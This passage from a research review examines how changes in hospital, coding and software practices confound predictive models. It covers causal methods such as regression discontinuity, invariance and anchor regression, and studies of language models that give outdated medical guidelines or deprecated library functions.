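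In *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance*, Scott, Redaniel and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 11,758 patients with scores between 10 and 30, at practices that tended to follow the guidance. Doctors prescribed statins to 13.3% of patients who scored 19 and 32.7% of those who scored 20, and the fitted lines showed a jump of 18 percentage points. Since most patients on both sides were not prescribed the drug, researchers have to divide any jump in the outcome by the jump in prescribing to estimate the effect of a prescription. For example, if average cholesterol fell by 0.24 mmol/L at the threshold, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.24/0.18, or about 1.33 mmol/L.

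The study estimated a fall of 1.33 (confidence interval 0.73 to 1.93), similar to what randomised trials have found. An ordinary regression comparing patients with and without prescriptions gave 0.86.

The method would fail if doctors nudged scores above 20, so the researchers checked whether patients clustered just above that score and found no sign of it. The method would also fail if something else changed at 20. To check for that, they used a negative control, hospital admission for injury or poisoning, which statins should not affect. A jump in these admissions at 20 would have meant that the two groups differed in something besides statins. The estimated jump was 0.19 percentage points, with an interval from −1.47 to 1.86.

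Some of the other results are too imprecise to be useful. Only 2.4% of the patients died, but the estimated effect on deaths was a fall of 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 10.1 to a rise of 2.8. The researchers also checked for a false effect on cholesterol at a score of 30, where no rule applied. They reported no evidence of one, but the interval ran from −82 to 58 mmol/L in patients whose average cholesterol was about 5.4. A threshold gives a fair comparison only among people close to it, and there are often too few of them to give a precise estimate.

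Negative controls can also be used to check models. For a model meant to detect a disease, the control is an outcome that the disease cannot affect. Knee arthritis doesn't determine whether someone drinks beer, so the X-ray networks that predicted beer drinking failed a negative control. Negative controls also help show whether a payment rule changed how a hospital codes. If a new rule pays more for sepsis, recorded wrist fractures should stay level. If they rise as fast as sepsis, the hospital may have started to code everything more fully, or its patients may have changed.

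### Looking for a relation that stays the same

Natural experiments deal with one practice change at a time. Another approach is to look for inputs whose relation to the label survives all of them. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, built a method on this condition. A set of inputs S is invariant if

P_e(Y | X_S) = P_e′(Y | X_S)

for every pair of environments e and e′, such as two hospitals or two periods. This means that patients with the same values of the chosen inputs have the same chance of the label everywhere. The researchers proved that using such a set is the best choice when the next environment could be as unfavourable as possible.

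In the hip X-ray example, 6% of the emergency department's images showed a fracture, compared with 1% of the clinic's. Suppose two hospitals both have these rates, but scanner A is in the emergency department at one and in the clinic at the other. An image from scanner A then has a 6% chance of showing a fracture at the first hospital and 1% at the second, so the scanner fails the condition. A visible crack meets the condition if it indicates a fracture equally often at both hospitals.

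If both hospitals had put scanner A in the emergency department, the chance would have been 6% at each, and the scanner would have passed the invariance test too. Researchers can therefore use invariance to reject a practice only if the practice varies between their environments.

Adding environments helps with this, but *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) points out that fewer predictors then pass. If anything except the label's own mechanism may change, the best remaining predictor uses only the label's direct causes. This is a serious restriction in medicine, because doctors diagnose largely from symptoms, which are effects of the disease.

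When researchers know what differs between populations, a model can use more than the causes of the outcome. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, use the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the cancer are safe inputs in both. A symptom that skin tone doesn't affect is also safe, and including it could improve the predictions, but the developer may not know which symptoms skin tone affects.

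Invariance fails when disease and practice change together. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner in the week an epidemic begins, and the share of patients who are ill doubles from 10% to 20%. Before and after, 80% of ill patients and 10% of the others have a fever. Among patients with a fever, the share who are ill rises from 47% to 67% because more patients are ill overall. Fever therefore fails the invariance condition, even though its biology hasn't changed.

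A search for invariant predictors would reject fever alone but accept fever combined with the scanner, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. Among patients with a fever, 47% of those imaged on the old scanner are ill, compared with 67% of those imaged on the new one. Each combination occurs in only one period, so nothing in the data contradicts the assumption that these rates are fixed.

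A billing rule that changes the label has the same effect. After the rule, patients with the same symptoms are twice as likely as before to have the diagnosis on record, so the relation between symptoms and recorded diagnosis is no longer stable. Adding the form field as a predictor makes the relation look stable again.

### Tests on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 tasks in health, employment, education and politics. For each task, they picked the inputs that most clearly cause the outcome and trained models on those alone. Models that used every input were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original setting and in a new one. The causal models sometimes used very few inputs, such as five out of 7,491 for predicting deaths from MIMIC records.

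Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the datasets were a poor test of the theory. In three of them, many of the supposedly causal inputs changed their relation to the outcome between settings, while many of the others did not. They also simulated data from

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is a cause of y, r is a list of other inputs, and s is 1 in training. If s was still 1 in the test, the model with all the inputs won. If s flipped to −1, the model that used only x won. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations also showed that the causal inputs win only after a strong shift. A practice change can be that strong, as when Zech and colleagues moved most of the pneumonia cases from one hospital to the other, but many are much milder.

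Guo and colleagues tried invariance methods on the Boston intensive care records, training on data from 2008–2016 and testing on data from 2017–2019. The methods did not substantially improve on ordinary retraining. Some trained a network so that one classifier would work equally well on its representations from every group of years, and others made the representations from different years look alike.

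Models trained on 2017–2019 data scored up to 0.071 higher in AUROC, so there was room to improve. During tuning, the invariance methods worked best at settings so weak that they barely affected training, and stronger settings didn't help. For sepsis, the label had probably changed along with the hospital's sampling habits. Making the inputs from different years look alike can't correct for a change in how those inputs relate to the label.

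A larger study found some benefit. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in North America, Europe and China. They give a good example of an unstable relation. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but the link between receiving them and dying depends on how ill patients have to be before doctors prescribe them. Their method minimises

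Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) Σ_e n_e (average error in e)²,

where e is a database and n_e is its number of cases. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model that predicts too high for one hospital's patients and too low for another's, even if the errors cancel out overall.

The penalty reduced the squared error in predicted creatinine by about 1% for several databases and about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, the one least like the others. These gains are larger than they look, because for some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improved model as to match the ordinary one. But the best γ was clear only in hindsight. The usual method of choosing it, leaving out one database at a time, gave values that were too small for the most unusual hospitals.

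### Heart failure and stroke through October 2015

*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023), a stable-learning study, is the most direct test around a dated practice change. It predicted heart failure and stroke from the insurance claims of patients with coronary artery disease. The AUROC of a model trained on data up to the end of 2013 declined gradually, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015, when ICD-10 came into use.

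The drop came even though the researchers had translated all the old codes into ICD-10 and kept only the first three characters of each. Its timing suggests that the inputs were mainly responsible. The months refer to when the model made its prediction, and the outcome came at least 90 days later. By July at the latest, the model was therefore predicting outcomes recorded in the new codes, but its inputs didn't change until October.

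They then tried to repair the models by reweighting the old records. If a code made up 2% of the old records and 4% of the new ones, patients with that code would count for more in training. The weights came from the three months after the switch, and testing began in January 2016. Reweighting raised the area under the precision-recall curve by an average of 0.002 to 0.020, depending on the model and task. Guessing scores about 0.5 on this measure in these data.

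The models were weak to begin with. When predicting heart failure a year ahead, one of the better models was right 53.2% of the time before reweighting and 53.3% after. Guessing would have been right half the time.

The researchers also found that training on reweighted old records predicted heart failure a year ahead better than training on three months of new records alone, with AUROCs of 0.660 and 0.582. This is a good reason to keep old data, but it is little evidence that the reweighting helped, because the comparison did not include the old records without weights.

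These studies seem to disagree about whether special training methods help, but they compared different things.

| Study | What differed between training and test | Comparison model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Years at one hospital | Ordinary training on the same years | No substantial gain |
| Lee and colleagues | Diagnosis codes before and after October 2015 | Ordinary training on records from before the switch | Small gains |
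| Londschien and colleagues | Hospitals on three continents | The same method without the penalty | Gains for some hospitals, mostly of 1% to 3% |
| Nastl and Hardt | Places, institutions or groups of people | Models with all the inputs | Causal inputs did worse in all 16 tasks |

Lee and colleagues set an easier test than Guo and colleagues, because their improved models used data from after the switch and their comparison model did not. A fairer comparison would have been an ordinary model trained on the old records plus the three new months. Even with the new data, the invariance method Lee and colleagues tried, of the kind that had failed in Boston, beat the ordinary model by no more than 0.01. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

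Whether these methods help also depends on the kind of shift. Reweighting can help when some codes become more common but keep the same meaning, and an invariance penalty can help when hospitals differ in ways already present in the training data. Neither is likely to help much when a hospital changes how it identifies sepsis.

Labels collected after the change can help a developer choose between candidate models. Kostin and colleagues proved for linear regression that if two candidates differ in average squared error by Δ, choosing the better one reliably takes a number of new labelled cases proportional to 1/Δ, so halving the difference doubles the number of cases. They also proved that no method can do it with many fewer. A developer can therefore detect the damage from a drastic change in practice with few new cases, but may need many to detect the damage from a subtle change.

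### Splitting a rise in errors into parts

When a model gets worse, its developer needs to know whether it is meeting different patients or whether the same patients now have different labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the rise in errors between these causes. Let P be the old data, Q the new data, and R(x) the model's error rate for patients with inputs x. S is a shared group, made up of the kinds of patient common in both. Then

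rise in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle term changes the relation between inputs and labels while keeping the patients fixed, and the outer terms do the reverse.

For example, suppose 80% of a hospital's patients used to come from clinics and 20% from the emergency department, and the proportions then reverse. The model's error rate stays at 10% for clinic patients but rises from 20% to 30% for emergency patients, so the overall error rate rises from 12% to 26%. The shared group is half clinic and half emergency patients, and the three terms are 3, 5 and 6 points. The new mix of patients accounts for the first and third terms, or nine of the 14 points, and the changed relation accounts for the other five.

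To find the shared group in real data, the researchers train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then give the most weight to the cases it can't identify as either. This step fails if a practice change adds a form field to the inputs, because the classifier will then always be right and no shared cases will remain. To prevent this, the developer would have to know about the field and leave it out. The researchers can also apply the method to a model's representation instead of the raw inputs, to test whether the representation still has the same relation to the label.

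Dividing the change in error more finely requires a causal graph. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) attribute the change to separate mechanisms in the graph using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a new scanner alone would add 2 points of error and a new labelling rule alone would add 4, but together they add 10. The scanner adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4 points. The labelling rule's share is the remaining 6.

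The graph has to be right, and the data often can't show whether it is. Zhang and colleagues describe two processes, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. In both, the average of the cause rises and a linear model's error increases by exactly the same amount. The increase should be attributed to X in the first process and to Y in the second. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that other detailed methods avoid needing a full graph, but only by assuming that the shift takes a particular form.

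Even a correct division may not reveal the cause. In the billing example, the whole effect would appear as a changed relation between symptoms and diagnoses, but the effect of a new strain of the disease that produced milder symptoms would appear the same way.

### Early warnings and what they leave open

Dividing up a rise in errors requires labels from after the change, which can take months to arrive. Monitoring only the inputs is quicker. Fernández-Narro and colleagues did this without a trained model or any outcomes. They estimated the distribution of MIMIC patients' details and diagnosis groups in each year, measured how much each pair of years differed, and plotted the years as points. A gradual change appears as a trail of points and an abrupt one as a gap.

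The years formed two clusters, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. The researchers also clustered the years by how well models that predicted death in hospital performed across them. For one measure, the share of deaths that a random forest correctly predicted, the clusters were 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The two groupings differ only in where they place 2014, one of the 12 years. By a standard test, the probability of such a close match by chance was about 2%.

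This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test treats the years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other. Any two series that each changed once around 2014 would have matched about as well. The researchers also analysed all 12 years together, so they did not test whether a hospital following the data as they arrived would have been warned in time.

A warning also doesn't show what caused it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. During its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have either. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients, not because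 the model had deteriorated. In the original group, the number was still only 22.

That case was easy to explain because somebody knew about the decision. In the last year of monitoring another Vanderbilt model, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to its predictions. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean better care or worse calibration. It could also mean that more patients were being readmitted to other hospitals, which Vanderbilt's records would miss.

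Monitoring alone can't show whether the patients changed or the records did. A hospital could learn more by having its current coders recode a sample of charts from before the change, without seeing the original codes. If they record the disease in 12% of charts where their predecessors recorded it in 6%, the coding changed, since the patients in those charts are the same. If they also record it in 6%, the patients may have changed, or doctors may have started writing down details that the old notes lack.

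## Changed practices in web-scale text

Researchers who train a model on the Boston intensive care records know which hospital produced them and at least roughly when. But language models learn largely from web pages, and usually nobody has recorded who wrote a passage, when, or under whose rules. A single training set can contain a hospital's 2012 protocol, ten copies of it on other sites, and the guideline that replaced it.

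The label is different too. A language model learns to predict the next word, so the label is whatever word the writer put next. After the words "the first choice of antibiotic is", the correct prediction depends on when and where the writer practised.

### Pages without reliable dates

In *DHPLT*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) assembled web text from three periods in 41 languages. They dated each page by when a crawler downloaded it rather than by the date printed on it, because a page published in 2024 can contain text from 2001. The download date shows only the latest the text could have been written. Text downloaded in 2015 can't be from 2016, but it could be 15 years older.

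*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) had the same problem with C4, a training collection from a 2019 crawl. It estimated each page's age from the date the Internet Archive first indexed it, but the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses, sometimes many months after the page appeared. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, could date only 219 of its 480 items, and 133 of those dates were estimates for a whole website.

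A recent crawl can also consist largely of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which versions each language model predicted best. The training data for the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models predicted the 2019 versions best. New crawls contain many old copies of articles, and software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences.

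Even a text's exact date would not identify the practice behind it, because practices differ between places at the same time. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the US and international editions of a reference work for doctors and built 731 patient cases around points where the editions differ. They note that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions.

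### Guidelines that replace each other

Medical guidelines are a good test case because they are institutional practices with a publication date. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) linked successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 guideline histories. They used language models to find differences between older and newer versions and to turn each difference into a multiple-choice question. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions, each offering the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

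GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. All the models tended to do worse on newer guidance, but their accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping at their training cutoffs. If missing later text were the only problem, accuracy should have stayed level until the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidance appears more often in training data because people cite it more widely. This is plausible, but they did not count how often any rule appeared, and the newer questions may simply have been harder.

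On questions about what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. These questions differed from the current ones only in the year, so a model that ignored the year would pick the newer rule and be wrong. GPT-5 did not ignore the year completely. It chose the old rule about 15% of the time when the question named the latest guideline and about 38% when it named the earlier one, though these figures come from slightly different tallies. Within a single topic, the models usually preferred the newer rule, even when asked for the older one.

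For topics with exactly two guidelines, Guan and colleagues also asked whether the old and new recommendations were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched at the right year for 3.6% of the topics and followed no coherent pattern for 78%. These figures may exaggerate how unreliable the individual answers were, because each topic required 54 yes-or-no answers. If one wrong answer was enough to break the pattern, a model that got each answer right 98% of the time, independently, would still fail on about two thirds of the topics. The percentages suggest there were only about 55 topics.

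Search tools gave limited help. With one set of tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidance and from 37.7% to 51.9% on old guidance. With another, its accuracy on current guidance fell by about three points. Guan and colleagues describe a failure in which the search found the right guideline along with documents that conflicted with it. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that web search raised the adherence of Google's Gemini models by 4.6 percentage points on newly updated guidance and 4.2 points on international guidance. Adherence was still far lower than when the models were given the right guideline directly.

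### When the new rule is in the prompt

Even when models are given the new guideline and don't have to remember it, they don't always apply it fully. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. A separate language model judged whether each answer recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new guidance.

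| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The larger models in the Qwen and Llama families did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it did not narrow significantly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, still had a gap of 20 points.

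Most of the gap seems to have a cause other than old training data. Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers. It kept outdated content in 5.9% of answers and blended old and new guidance in 4.5%, so these two errors can account for at most about a quarter of the failures. Many of the other failed answers left out a detail or a condition, or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. The old recommendation was also in the prompt, so a model could have copied it from there without having learned it in training.

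Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the guideline had added something new. That makes sense, because a new recommendation often has no older version to keep. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but did not make it significantly more likely to incorporate the revision fully.

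### Training on new guidance against the old

Another approach is to train a model on the contrast between current guidance and its alternatives. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this with US cancer guidelines and the small model Qwen3-4B in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They first asked the model whether each current recommendation was correct. When it answered no, they recorded its alternative answer and its explanation of the difference, and used these to write training questions.

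They presented the same updates in four formats. The best was the extended matching question, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so the model has to match each patient to a suitable treatment. It raised accuracy on a cancer staging test from 57.6% to 64.8%. The other three formats, which deal with one case at a time, reached 61.5% to 62.7%.

The improvement is useful, but the model may not have replaced old practice with new. The "old" answers were whatever the model preferred to the current guidance, and some may never have appeared in any guideline. The questions also trained the model to choose the current recommendation without teaching it when the earlier one applied.

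One of the tests shows the danger of scoring an updated model against old labels. The model's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer questions, for which the guidance had not changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer questions, for which the answer key was largely outdated. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the key. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same lung cancer questions, so either it had learned the old guidance very well or the key is less outdated than they think.

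### Old functions in new code

Programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When the maintainers of a library deprecate a function, they advise against using it and usually plan to remove it. In June 2021, for example, the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Public code still contains both functions.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight libraries. They took 28,125 real functions that used either the old or the new version, cut each one off just before that use, and asked seven models to continue. Most continuations used neither version. Of the rest, 25% to 37% used the deprecated one, depending on the model.

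The models chose the deprecated version 70% to 90% of the time when the preceding code came from a function that had used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time when the code came from a function that had used the replacement. In addition to a fixed preference for old functions, the models had therefore learned which variables and function calls tend to accompany each version, and these are a clue to when the code was written.

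Whether that helps depends on the project. If the project still runs the old version of the library, the old function may be the right choice. But if someone has updated the library and kept the old coding style, the same clue leads the model to recommend a function that may no longer work. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explores removing deprecated usage from models, which would suit the updated project better than one still on the old version.

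These models are now very dated, but newer ones have a related problem. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of three libraries. Accuracy was about the same across versions for functions that had never changed, but it fell towards the newest versions for functions that had. The models' training cutoffs did not explain the fall. The cause may be that newer functions have had less time to accumulate examples online, as Guan and colleagues suggest for guidelines.

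Describing what the missing function does, without naming it, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version number did not raise it further, although the models tried to adjust their answers to it. This is fairly direct evidence that they had not connected the version number to the differences between versions. Giving three of the models more time to reason raised their scores, but the decline was just as steep.

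Not all of the errors were old habits, however. When models chose the wrong function, they tended to fall back on common functions that work in most versions, and hardly ever chose one that belonged to another version. They confused versions more clearly when they had to list a function's parameters from memory, where generally 6% to 14% of their answers were right for a different version. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a model may not follow the correct documentation even when it is supplied.

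### What models represent about time

A model could handle changed practices better if it represented when each piece of information was valid, or at least where it came from. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model represents when it learned something. They trained a small language model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, and replaced the names with invented ones so that the model could not rely on facts from earlier training. A probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it had not been trained on. After the model had trained for 30 more rounds on all six sets mixed together, probe accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing.

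This shows that a model can retain the order in which it was trained on texts, which is different from the order in which people wrote them. With the six sets mixed from the start, the probe did no better than chance. *TiMoE* (2025) points out that standard pretraining also mixes text from all periods, so a 2012 protocol and its 2022 replacement may reach the model in either order.

Models do learn something about calendar time from the text itself. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there" and checking whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. Across 13 models without further training, the tense switched, on average, within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

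The researchers then told models with further training, such as chatbots, that it was a different year. The models stated the year they had been given in 94.6% of cases, but switched tense at that year in only 1.7%. Verb tense is very different from medical practice, but the result shows that a model can repeat the date it has been given while parts of its behaviour stay tied to the period of its training data.

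The best evidence for knowledge that depends on context comes from Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the year, then copied its internal numbers at the end of the person's name from one run into the other. The model's output shifted towards the answer that was true in the copied year, while answers from other years barely changed. A general signal for the year, estimated from other names, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the models had combined the year with the particular subject.

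This experiment shows that models can store competing facts and use a date to choose between them. But it included only subjects for which a model already answered correctly for at least two different years. Web pages about footballers also often give the years a player spent at each club, whereas a page of treatment advice may not identify the guideline it follows.

Adding dates to the text can itself cause errors. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with the date of its last revision and a supposed collection date. The collection date doesn't affect which version is more up to date. But when the researchers swapped the two collection dates, so that the older version's matched the date in the question, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage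 points. Telling the models to ignore the collection date barely helped. The effects were small for two of the strongest commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so better models may overcome this weakness.

These experiments leave a serious gap because none of them tested whether a model represents the institution behind a passage, such as the hospital whose protocol the passage follows.

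### Pretraining one year at a time

Developers can also separate text by period during training. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models trained from scratch, each with a strict cutoff in a different year from 2013 to 2024, to stop a model that analyses the past from using knowledge of later events. *TiMoE* divides the text into periods and trains a model on each. To answer a question about 2018, it combines only the models trained on text up to that year.

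Both approaches need to know when people wrote the text, so errors in page dates affect both. They also separate practices only by date. A model with a 2015 cutoff can't have learned a 2016 guideline, but it still mixes different hospitals' rules from 2015 and earlier. The approaches are useful for studying changes in practice mainly because researchers can compare models from successive years and see when an answer changed.

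### Outdated knowledge or a hidden confounder

A model that recommends last decade's treatment has outdated knowledge, but that alone doesn't show that it relied on a confounder the way the pneumonia network relied on the source hospital. Showing that would require evidence that some mark of the period or institution changes the model's recommendation for the same patient.

Suppose a training collection has 900 pages that recommend drug A, all from before a guideline changed, and 300 later pages that recommend drug B. Around the same time, doctors renamed the disease. The old name appears on 80% of the earlier pages and 10% of the later ones, and the new name appears on the rest. Among pages with the old name, 720 recommend drug A and 30 recommend drug B. Among pages with the new name, 180 recommend drug A and 270 recommend drug B. A model that learned these frequencies would give drug A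 a probability of 96% if a doctor used the old name and 40% if the doctor used the new one, even for the same patient.

The name would be a shortcut here, and the change of period would be the confounder. TempoMed-Bench can't detect this because it varies the year in the question but not incidental marks such as the name. ChronoEvo tests whether a model applies guidance it is given. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing for the shortcut, because they found that the surrounding code strongly affected the choice of function. But they compared different pieces of code rather than the same task written in two styles, and the old function would have been correct for some projects.

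### Two views and a test between them

On an optimistic view, large and varied training data solves the problem. A model trained on text about thousands of hospitals in many periods can learn that each rule belongs to a certain context, and use clues in the prompt to identify that context. The experiment with footballers supports this, as does Pike's finding that observation patterns helped at new hospitals once the training data came from many hospitals. The two strongest models' resistance to swapped collection dates also suggests that some of these errors fade as models improve.

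The pessimistic view is that web-scale text contains so many practices that nobody can label each one. Researchers who search for stable relations need to know which environment each example came from, and it is hard to recognise a sparse autoencoder's features as practices without dates or sources to compare them with. The results on library versions support this view, since naming the version did not help. Larger Qwen models were more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy fell just as steeply as the library versions got newer.

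Each view may be right about different practices. Models seem to learn context best when the text states it, as pages about football transfers often do. But people rarely write down why a hospital ward takes blood at 4 am, let alone when that practice was in use.

To decide between the explanations for a given practice, researchers could write four versions of the same patient case, using either the old or new name for the disease and a date from either before or after the guideline changed. The table shows which drug a model would be expected to recommend under each explanation.

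| Prompt | Model uses the stated context | Model uses the incidental mark | Model has only outdated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old name, earlier year | A | A | A |
| New name, earlier year | A | B | A |
| Old name, later year | B | A | A |
| New name, later year | B | B | A |

The two middle rows show whether a model relies on the name or the year, because in those rows the two clues point to different drugs. A real model would probably rely partly on each, so researchers should measure how much each clue changes the probability of drug A.

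They would also need to show that the effect of the name came from the training data. They could train two small models on the same dated pages, but change the disease's name on some pages in the second set so that each name appeared equally often with each drug. If the name affected only the first model's recommendation, the link between name and drug in the original pages was responsible. They could then test the optimistic view by repeating the experiment with larger models and more varied sources, since that view predicts that the name's effect should shrink and the year's should grow. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model takes roughly 2,000 hours on a single processor of the kind used for *DatedGPT*, which a university could manage.

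This test works only for practices that researchers already know about, since they have to write the two versions of the case. To find others, they could give the same cases to a series of models with training cutoffs a year apart and look for abrupt changes in the answers. Such a change wouldn't show whether medicine or record-keeping had changed, but it would narrow the search to a particular year.
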